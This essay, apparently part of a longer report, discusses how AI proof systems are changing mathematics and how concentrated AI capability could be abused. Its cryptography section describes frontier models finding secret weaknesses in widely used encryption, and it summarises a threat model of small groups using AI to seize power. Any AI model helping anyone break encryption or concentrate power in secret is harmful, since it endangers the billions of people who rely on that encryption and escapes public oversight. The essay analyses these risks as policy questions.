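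The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, held a meeting on the subject in London on October 29, 2026. Ben Green, who organized it with his Oxford colleague Jonathan Keating, opened by saying that there could be a golden age of mathematics, "but much of what we value is under threat". Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that the hall was full and more than 750 people attended online. The Society's description, reproduced in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), lists discovery, proof checking, human understanding, publishing, recognition, research culture and early careers among the topics, but doesn't mention what other sciences need from mathematics.

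### Understanding and correct results

In 1994 the geometer William Thurston wrote that measuring mathematical progress in theorems was a bit like printing out the first 10,000 primes. He said that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. Collas applies this to AI, calling theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of mathematical work, whose product is understanding. If he is right, and if machine-made proofs don't improve people's understanding, then AI makes the residue easy to produce but leaves understanding as scarce as before.

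In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) writes that one of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians adopted the definitions, which appear in a 700-page book, but Bessis owes his reputation mainly to using one of them to solve a famous problem. An AI system given his definitions could probably prove the theorem quickly today, but that would show little about whether it could have invented them.

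Readers may also learn less from machine-made proofs. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) write that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell". A good proof explains why the result holds and which steps are difficult. Klowden and Tao worry that a machine trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that pass every check but give little insight. Insight also makes a proof more robust, because a reader who can follow its strategy can often fix an error such as a wrong sign.

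*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) found that AI systems tend to build an argument from basic tools where a person would cite a later, established result, and that they are more likely to differ from people when the proofs are complex. A proof that rederives Pythagoras's theorem without naming it is as correct as one that cites it, but the reader may not notice that the proof depends on that theorem.

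Optimists reply that AI can both prove theorems and explain them. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that mathematicians already sometimes find chatbots better at explaining papers than the people who wrote them. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that people have always handled complexity by inventing abstractions. Undergraduates can now learn quantum mechanics, which took brilliant scientists generations to develop, and Barak expects AI to compress its own findings in the same way. History partly supports him, but people made those earlier abstractions for other people, whereas companies train their provers mainly to be correct, which is much easier to score than clarity.

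How much a loss of understanding matters for infrastructure depends on how often people in other fields need to know why a result is true. Around 1950 Richard Hamming devised a code that adds three check digits to every four binary digits of data. Any two of its 16 valid blocks differ in at least three places, so if one digit flips, the damaged block is still closer to the original than to any other valid block, and a circuit can restore it. A company that makes memory chips needs to know that the code corrects such errors, but it can use the code without knowing why it works.

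An epidemiologist who uses a formula may need to know why it works. Suppose each person with a disease would infect four others if nobody were immune. According to a standard formula, the epidemic shrinks once more than 75% of people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. But the formula assumes that people mix at random. Imagine a country of four equal towns whose residents rarely travel, where everyone in three towns is immune and nobody in the fourth is. The country has reached 75%, yet each early case in the fourth town still infects four people. Someone who understands why the formula works can see that immunity must pass 75% in each town separately.

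A formal proof would help by listing random mixing among its assumptions, and an AI system might spot the problem if the epidemiologist described the towns. She would still have to realize that the towns were worth mentioning. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for the Netherlands, argues that people must stay responsible for understanding results and standing behind them, partly because this keeps mathematics valuable to other disciplines.

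A LessWrong post about Bessis's essay, also titled *The fall of the theorem economy*, argues for answers more bluntly, saying that anyone offered "a provably correct cure for cancer for $5" should take it. That is true, but no proof can replace the clinical trial a cure needs, so the memory chip is a better example. Thurston's objection therefore has some force against infrastructure when users must adapt a result to circumstances its authors didn't foresee, but very little when they can use the result as it stands.

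### Problems chosen because machines can solve them

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. About 60 people from ten countries took part, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A smaller working group, convened by Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, spent eight months drafting the text and collecting comments from other mathematicians. The declaration appeared in June 2026 and describes the technology as of May, before AI systems proved the Navier–Stokes theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

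The working group warns of five threats:

- AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments faster than reviewers can check them.
- Models draw on published work without crediting it.
- Hiring and funding may start to reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage people who lack access to it or refuse to use it.
- Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before experts can evaluate them.
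- Mathematicians may lose their autonomy, as people come to choose questions for "their amenability to automated mathematics, rather than expert judgment of their deeper significance".

Mathematicians who warn about a loss of autonomy argue that technology companies have far more money and computing power than universities, and benefit most from problems that a machine can solve and check. They expect mathematicians with tight budgets to move toward those problems, even if others matter more, because successes attract funding, jobs and attention.

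The group recommends that mathematicians disclose the tools they use, take full responsibility for correctness, and look for the sources behind a model's ideas. It also asks them to consider whether a small or noncommercial tool would do, even if it takes longer. It wants mathematical organizations to insist on peer-reviewed publication and support laboratories independent of industry. It asks governments to protect authors' rights, regulate AI companies, invest in public computing, and consult experts instead of believing "the hype". It asks companies that work with mathematicians to meet the profession's standards and let employees speak openly about company policy.

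The available figures fit the warning about autonomy but don't establish it. AI use has grown fastest in the branches of mathematics with the fewest outside users, but that could happen without anybody changing what they work on. Evidence that mathematicians had moved into those branches because of AI would be more convincing.

Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, is optimistic about AI but makes a related complaint about spending. He thinks AI could also find patterns in mathematical data, search for useful objects and solve differential equations, but companies and their investors have spent orders of magnitude more on proving theorems with language models. He says the race to settle famous conjectures is "sucking the air out of the room". This should worry researchers in other sciences more than mathematicians, because problems in fields such as engineering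 are more likely to involve solving equations.

Some mathematicians would refuse to use AI at all. Barak discusses a proposal by the mathematician Weinreich that departments reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI and give AI-free papers extra weight in promotions. Barak replies that anyone who cares about applications can't ignore discoveries made with AI, and wonders whether an AI-free paper could cite them. The Fields medalist Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but didn't sign the declaration. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) explains that he fears "the possible destruction of mathematical culture" but sees no practical way to slow the development.

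Commercial pressure could also push research toward the needs of people outside mathematics. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that market forces will take over pure mathematics and make it inseparable from utility, as it was in ancient Babylon. Many mathematicians would hate this, but a chemist might welcome it. For mathematics as infrastructure, commercial pressure is harmful only when it leads research away from what users need. That happens when companies pursue famous conjectures for publicity, but probably not when a customer is paying for a verified chip.

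### Who keeps the knowledge alive

Collas argues that AI mathematics creates an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others without paying for it. Machines now find and check proofs cheaply, but somebody still has to read each result, connect it with earlier work, repair its presentation and teach it. This work takes years and falls to university researchers whom the companies don't pay. Yet the companies depend on these researchers for a body of well-explained mathematics to train on and a community of experts whose judgment makes a claim credible. If nobody funds the researchers, both will shrink.

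He reports that published papers and online forums were disappointing as training material, so companies had to commission new explanations from mathematicians. This supports his view that explained mathematics is valuable, but weakens his claim that the companies don't pay for it. They pay for the explanations they need for training, though they may not share them with anyone else.

Collas also cites a 2001 review by the economists Ammon Salter and Ben Martin, who counted published knowledge as only one of six ways that basic research benefits the economy. The others include trained people, new methods and networks of researchers. For example, Americans made much more use of the translated Soviet papers once they could talk to people who understood them.

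A flood of results can also drive people away from a field. As a graduate student in the 1970s, Thurston proved a series of major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to read, and other people saw little credit left to get. In his later work he concentrated on definitions and ways of thinking, which he called the infrastructure, and was slow to publish proofs so that others could get credit for them. Bessis regrets announcing his best theorem on a conference slide and never writing out the proof, because his claim removed anyone else's incentive to write one.

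AI companies have the opposite incentive. In September, Ken Ono of Axiom told about 150 people at the University of California, Berkeley, that the profession students were graduating into "might not even exist". They reacted with anger and frustration, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) criticizes the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman for his predictions about the end of human mathematics, partly because they demoralize young mathematicians.

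The loss of expertise could be slow enough to overlook. Suppose a field has 200 experts, 5% of whom retire each year, and trains ten replacements a year. If it starts training only five, it will still have about 160 experts after ten years, and the number will keep falling toward 100. If it trains none, about 43 will remain after 30 years. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a chance that mathematical expertise will be "totally lost".

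"Knowledge Collapse", a June 2026 essay in Boston Review by a participant in the Leiden workshop, draws on an economic model from Daron Acemoglu's team. In the model, people who work out their own problems also add to shared knowledge. If AI gives them good enough answers, they may stop making the effort. One long-run outcome is that "all human knowledge is ultimately destroyed". The model shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

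The essay is more concerned with culture and training. Mathematicians share their ideas freely and trust each other partly because each has a reputation to protect. The essay quotes Andrew Blumberg of First Proof, who says machines have no such constraint and can produce "an endless succession of wrong proofs". Lean largely solves this problem for formal proofs, but it does nothing about training. The essay reports that cuts eliminated 200 mathematics PhDs in the United States this year, and calculates that the market value of mathematical AI ventures would pay for that many every year for 500 years. The comparison gives an idea of the imbalance, although a company's market value isn't money that anyone can spend on students.

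Bessis argues that formal libraries don't solve the problem of upkeep, even though computers preserve the proofs. People curated Mathlib so that later work could build on its definitions, whereas he sees nothing reusable in Math, Inc.'s 200,000 lines on sphere packing. He argues that an unintelligible proof adds nothing to the body of mathematics, even if it is correct. The Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced his proof of it in four pages, alongside 17 million lines of Lean. By comparison, Mathlib has about 2.3 million lines after nine years.

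Bessis overstates his case a little, because people can still learn that a theorem is true from a proof that nobody can read. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved this way, a physicist who had been assuming it could stop worrying about it. But if she needed a slightly different statement, a readable proof might show her how to change the argument, while with an unreadable one she would have to pay for an AI system to start again.

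Poor upkeep can also mislead AI tools. Tao helped start an effort to record on a website of open problems what AI search tools had found in the literature about each problem. Klowden and Tao describe how the tools then treated those records as authoritative, so they had more trouble finding anything new.

The optimists expect AI to help with upkeep. Collas himself says that a doctoral student can now test an intuition in an afternoon, which used to take months. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that mathematicians use AI to repair and formalize the existing literature. They also expect many academic jobs to survive, because students want human teachers and universities generally can't divert endowments for mathematics to other uses. But keeping those jobs wouldn't guarantee upkeep, since professors can stay employed without working to understand machine-made proofs.

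Changing what departments reward might help more. Gowers would give more credit to people who explain and integrate machine results than to people who generate them. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), which presents the findings of 32 mathematicians who met in October, also recommends changing academic incentives. It further recommends that subject experts guide how formal libraries are built and maintained.

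The risk of decay is the most serious of the four objections for anyone who wants infrastructure, because infrastructure must stay dependable for decades. This doesn't mean the profession must keep its present size, since AI can probably update old code and explain old proofs, and a fairly small number of experts could check the most widely used definitions. But somebody outside the companies must be able to tell whether a formal statement means what its users think, and people usually learn to do that by doing mathematics. Barak adds that basic research takes so long to pay off that nobody could soon tell whether a community of machines was doing it as well as people had.

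### Deciding what matters

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, starts from the assumption that proofs are already easy to produce in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog. He argues that mathematicians used to treat a result as important, more or less automatically, if it solved a notoriously difficult problem. Because machines can now overcome technical difficulties on demand, difficulty is now weak evidence of importance. People have to decide what they want from mathematics, and a machine can help them explore the options but can't decide what matters to them.

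Critics might call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman agrees, but he says that doing so is part of a mathematician's job. Nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold after somebody discovered how to make it.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao has a similar view. He thinks results may arrive faster than people can process them, and that mathematicians will have to decide which ones matter. One person spending just an hour on each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would need about 18 working weeks to read them.

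Braverman mainly defends a role for mathematicians. He puts the American academic research community at roughly 8,000 people, and argues that society needs mathematically trained people to stay in charge of machines that do most of the thinking. Etingof and Gerovitch also expect the profession to change its values. They want it to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication counts, and to judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. They hope this will reward understanding and judgment, which a list of papers no longer demonstrates.

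Other fields often don't need mathematicians to decide what matters. A chip designer who wants a circuit verified doesn't care whether the theorem is interesting, and if a correct answer costs $5, she can ask her own questions. Mathematicians' judgment matters more in a shared library, where somebody has to choose definitions that thousands of later proofs will use. It also matters to people who don't yet know how to state their problem mathematically. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British academy's view that human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions and translating discoveries into wider use.

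Avigad worries that the real danger of replacement is that disciplines that now look to mathematics for guidance will turn to AI instead. A biologist who asks an AI system for a theorem is still using mathematics, although mathematicians have lost a role. But if a model trained on data gives her a good enough prediction, as Aardvark does for its users with the weather, she may not need a new theorem at all. AI would then be the infrastructure, and AI mathematics would be a small part of it.

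Avigad expects mathematics to remain useful because it provides efficient methods. A language model could multiply two large numbers by writing out every digit it carries, but a calculator does it faster and with very little computation.

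## How a few holders of mathematical capability could abuse it

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and were keeping the details from nearly everyone who relies on it. Both told the US government about their findings, and there is no public evidence that either has misused them. But the case shows that a private company can hold a mathematical result that matters to billions of people who don't know what it is.

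### From concentration to abuse

The argument that concentrated mathematical capability is dangerous has four premises: a few organizations have the strongest AI systems for mathematics, they can keep their results secret, some results give their holder power over other people, and outsiders can't see which results a holder has. If all four are true, a company or government could harm people with little risk of being found out.

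The first two steps are easy to accept. In the October round of First Proof, the only system built on an open-weight model solved none of the problems, and no general rule obliges anyone to publish a theorem. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Outsiders may therefore not know what those models can do or what results they have produced.

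The third step holds for only a few results. A company that privately knew the Riemann hypothesis to be true would gain almost no power. Power comes from results about things that other people rely on, and cryptography is the clearest case. A computer can instantly multiply the primes 89 and 97 to get 8,633. Recovering the primes from the product takes longer, and for a 600-digit product of two large primes, nobody has published a practical method that runs on existing computers. RSA encryption depends on that difficulty, yet nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. People trust RSA because decades of attempts to break it have failed, and they would go on trusting it if somebody succeeded in secret. Users of infrastructure normally benefit from not having to recheck it, but here they wouldn't notice that it had been broken.

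*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more general mechanism. People who wanted to seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI could do much of that work. One danger the paper identifies is exclusive access, where only a few leaders of a company or government can use the best AI for planning, weapons design or hacking.

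Codebreaking used to require many people. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center of the Second World War, had about 9,000 staff at its peak. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is about 95% if five people know it, but less than 1% if 500 do. If AI lets five people do the work of 500, it removes most of the potential whistleblowers.

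Davidson and colleagues are mainly reasoning about future systems, and breaking encryption wouldn't by itself give anyone control of a country. But the point about needing fewer people already applies to cryptography, where AI now lets one or two people do work that used to take a team.

### HAWK and the RSA records

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message or a software update. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

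Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attacker needs, so halving the strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. A computer running a trillion steps a second would need about ten billion billion years for the 2¹²⁸ steps it takes to break a key with 128-bit strength. It would break one with 64-bit strength in about seven months, and a thousand such computers would do so in about five hours. Real attacks usually run fewer steps per second.

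HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it. If Anthropic had kept the flaw secret, other reviewers might have found it anyway. If they hadn't, HAWK might have become a standard, and Anthropic would have had a head start on forging HAWK signatures.

In September, AI coding agents helped people break the public record for factoring an RSA number twice in 16 days. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896. Their agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines, so the records owed more to engineering than to mathematics. Weis said that many organizations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still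 use. Most current RSA keys have 2,048 bits and are far harder to break.

In each case the finders published their success within a short time. They handled the next findings differently.

### What companies and governments have said officially

On November 30 Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. This research has little practical effect and is separate from the secret findings, though many people later confused the two. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* that outside cryptographers noted the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic had shown the work to those cryptographers and to the government before publishing it, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

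Two days later, the NSA, the American agency that both breaks codes and protects government communications, and two other agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA described the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

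These two descriptions are probably compatible. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A weakness that nobody can exploit in 2026 may still matter for a message that has to stay secret until 2040.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the center had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

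Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that the findings were theirs. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the federal standards agency, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public.

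The companies are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They gave the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They don't give a separate reason for each thing they withhold, but they say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Publishing the methods would defeat that purpose. They justify looking for weaknesses by saying that finding them early gives defenders time to act.

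Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said that it too had been briefed but couldn't share all the details. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main kinds of encryption on the web, could be at risk. A hospital deciding which systems to replace first has only hints like this to guide it.

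### Reports from unnamed sources, and what remains unknown

All reports of a research pause rely on unnamed sources or give no source. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had reportedly slowed nearly to a standstill in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinates with it.

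VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private talks took place in the summer and that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

The NSA didn't respond to Reuters at first, but on December 8 it disputed the reports, saying that it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if the agency asked three companies to pause one kind of research, so the denial doesn't settle whether it did.

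Two public remarks make some government pressure plausible, though neither confirms that the NSA asked for a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government "correctly has decided" that it gets to determine who sees such work and when. The December 5 statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Including that view would make more sense if someone had suggested slowing research.

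Which algorithms are weaker, and by how much, is still secret. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem may be in common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the promised level of security, even one that would take a billion years, so the rumor could be true and the curve still safe in practice.

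Outsiders also don't know whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses. Soghoian, an independent security expert, considers this the question underlying all the others. If the NSA had found them, it might have spent years reading messages that their senders thought were private.

*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people speculated without details of the discovery, with some fearing that banks and much of the internet had only days or weeks left. These events support the fourth step of the argument well, because leading experts still had to guess what the discovery was even after two governments and both companies had confirmed that it existed.

 

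### Four routes to abuse

Breaking other people's security is the form of abuse with the most evidence. The companies and the US government have officially confirmed that the capability exists, but not that anyone has misused it. The US government has probably misused private mathematical knowledge before. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST dropped the generator in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness.

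Holders could also trade on private knowledge. Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves, and its price fell sharply after the December 2 warning. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the companies' statement on December 5, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Someone who knew the wording in advance and bought $10 million of bitcoin could have made about $320,000 in a few hours, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

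People have traded on similar knowledge before. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical and took them to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against the shares and then published the findings. The shares fell about 5% that day. Few people would call it abuse to profit from being better at mathematics than competitors, as the mathematician Edward Thorp did. He says he was trading with a formula for pricing options in the late 1960s, several years before Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published theirs. The MedSec case is more troubling because patients depended on the pacemakers.

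Holders could also deny people access or charge them too much. Access is already being denied in cryptography to prevent attacks, a reason many people would accept. But a university researcher testing a new scheme does much the same work as an attacker, so the safeguards may also block her. Holders could also use access to information as leverage. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the findings have agreed to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers' own work might be classified, leaving them unable to read it.

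Overcharging is only a theoretical risk for now, because the cost of a correct answer in First Proof fell sharply between June and October and several companies compete for the same customers. The risk would become more serious if one company pulled far ahead or if laboratories came to depend on a single supplier.

The last route is steering research. If the reports of a pause are right, one agency stopped or slowed a line of work by speaking to three companies. That would have been much harder when the work was spread across universities. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to warn an engineering society that publishing cryptography papers might break export laws, but researchers presented their papers anyway. The reported pause may well have been sensible. But an agency could stop research the same way for a worse reason, such as protecting a weakness it was exploiting, though nobody has shown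 that this happened.

### How long a secret lead lasts

If rivals soon find the same results, a holder has little time to abuse them. The best-known precedent is public-key encryption, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1970, James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that it was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson then found practical methods. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997, by which time outside researchers had rediscovered all of it and built an industry on it.

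| Finding | Found in secret | Found in public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now known as RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a general technique for attacking ciphers | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

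The first three cases suggest that a secret lead lasts only a few years, even when the holder says nothing. The fourth is a reason not to rely on that. IBM's researchers knew the technique when they designed a cipher that became a US standard, and they made the cipher resist it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because disclosure would have reduced America's advantage over other countries. The table is also biased, because it can include only secrets that somebody eventually revealed, and longer leads may still be secret.

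AI probably shortens these leads. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that other companies with similar models could too. If five other laboratories each had a 10% chance of finding the same weakness in any three months, the chance that at least one would find it within a year would be about 88%. This assumes that their chances are independent, but laboratories often use similar methods and hire each other's staff. The two companies also haven't said they found the same weaknesses.

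But the public doesn't learn of a result just because a second company discovers it. Both companies reported their findings to the same government. If a few more parties had the result, it would be harder for any one of them to keep an exclusive advantage, but each could also use it against people who didn't know about it.

One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". If he is right, no single holder will have an advantage for long. The public may be no safer, though, because a rival who caught up in 90 days would have years to attack organizations that are slow to adopt post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, but Matishak and Martin report that federal agencies have until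 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems.

Even a short lead can do permanent harm. A spy who has stored ten years of a company's encrypted messages might need only a few weeks with a working attack to read them, and switching to better encryption afterward wouldn't make those messages secret again.

### Whether checking and warnings are enough

Anyone can check a published proof, which is one reason to expect AI mathematics to be more trustworthy than most AI output. But a proof assistant protects people only from false results, not from true ones they never see. An attacker could also use one to make sure that a secret method works.

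Honest disclosure is easier when outsiders can check a result. Anyone could confirm the September factoring records by multiplying the two factors, without learning anything that endangered a real user. Nobody has offered a similar demonstration for the December findings, so the public has to trust the companies and the government when they say there is no immediate threat, and nobody outside those institutions can check how much time is left.

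The best reply to the whole argument is that those who found the weaknesses warned people. Anthropic published the flaw in HAWK, and both companies reported the later weaknesses to the government. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight technology companies back faster migration. Users can protect themselves by following that advice, even if they don't know the details of the weaknesses. VandeHei calls the cooperation smart and proactive. People who wanted to exploit the weaknesses would hardly have urged everyone to switch.

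This is good evidence about how two companies behaved on one occasion, but weaker evidence about what a trading firm, a less careful company or a hostile government would do with such a result. Both companies also had an incentive to disclose, because they depend on the same internet encryption as everyone else. They would have less reason to disclose a result that would hurt only a competitor.

Telling the government also gives the result to the NSA, whose job includes breaking codes. The United States has a process for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian argues that the process favors secrecy. The NSA's handling of EternalBlue, a way of breaking into Windows computers, shows the risk. The agency reportedly used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A group that had obtained the tool published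 it in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts.

EternalBlue exploited a programming mistake, which Microsoft could fix with an update, but if the weakness is in an algorithm's mathematics, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, reports that the companies have restricted access to their findings and tightened security, which lowers the risk of theft. But outsiders can't inspect that security, and the people whose messages depend on it had no say in who would hold the findings.

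## Proposals for access, disclosure and control

No proposal so far would both widen access to AI mathematics and do much to prevent its misuse. Public AI systems would help mathematicians, and perhaps other scientists, but a fully open one would also help attackers. Independent experts can make disclosure more trustworthy, but only if companies show them the findings. The restrictions that the NSA was reportedly weighing in December 2026 might stop some attackers but would also take tools away from people who defend against attacks.

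### A public machine for mathematicians

Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, proposes a Mathematical Universal Machine, an AI system that would belong to the scientific community rather than to a few companies. It would combine a language model with a library of known results and tools such as Lean. Anyone could download its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and every user would get the same computing budget. A laboratory set up with UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, would update the machine with new papers once a year. Mathematicians would govern it, for instance through the International Mathematical Union, and states, universities and charities would pay for it.

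Runge also wants the machine to measure mathematical progress, so that publications could concentrate on helping people understand that progress. He defines the machine's horizon as all the statements it can prove with at least a chosen probability on a fixed budget. If the probability is one half and the budget is $5, a lemma that the machine proves in six attempts out of ten is inside the horizon, and one that it proves in one attempt out of ten is outside. If somebody publishes a definition, and after the next update the machine proves the harder lemma in seven attempts out of ten, the definition has widened the horizon and its author gets credit. That would reward work that a count of theorems misses. But the test needs theorems that people have proved and the machine has not learned, and each one stops being a fair test once the machine learns it.

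Funding is the plan's main weakness. A frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and may be out of date within months. Governments already fund science on this scale. The members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory, pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year for it, although no company was building a rival to its collider. UNESCO may also be an awkward host, because the United States announced in 2025 that it would leave the organization at the end of 2026.

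None of Runge's six principles for the machine deals with misuse. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored, so anyone with enough hardware could use a public machine as good as the frontier labs' models to look for weaknesses in encryption. Keeping the weights private would allow some monitoring, but would sacrifice the openness Runge wants. He also promises access only to "the mathematical community", so a chemist might still have to ask a mathematician.

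### Computing time as a shared facility

Governments could instead pay for computing and let scientists decide what to run on it. The Leiden Declaration calls for public investment of this kind, and some already exists. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in 2024, partly with computing donated by companies. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

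Such facilities often allocate time the way telescopes do. Scientists submit proposals, a panel of other scientists ranks them, and the best ones get time. This suits a long search for a new algorithm, but a three-month wait would be unreasonable for a lemma that costs $5 to prove. It would make more sense to give every researcher a small allowance automatically and keep the panels for large requests.

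Computing time alone may not produce much mathematics. A public facility can run only open models unless a company lends it a better one, and the one open-weight system in First Proof's October round solved none of the problems. A government could instead buy access to the companies' models, though the companies would still decide which questions their models answer. At recent prices, $10 million would pay for nearly 48,000 correct answers at $210 each, or about 1,000 solutions to open problems at $10,000 each.

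A shared facility would be easier to protect from misuse than a model with open weights, because its staff know who the users are and can look into large requests. But staff could still miss an attempt at codebreaking, because the user can describe the project as number theory, and that description is often true.

### Systems that research groups run themselves

Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, addresses the smaller problem of how a research group can keep track of what its AI agents produce. At present each researcher talks to a separate agent, and what they learn rarely reaches the rest of the group. The proposed software would keep a shared record of conversations, proofs and documents, showing which person each agent was acting for. By default, the agents would also formalize the results that the group accepts as a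 Lean library.

Each group would run the software itself. A small group could manage with two laptops and its members' own AI subscriptions, running long jobs overnight. A department might add a server and an account with a spending limit, and a university could serve many groups and run open models on its own machines. This is the easiest of the public proposals to start because it doesn't require a national program or a treaty.

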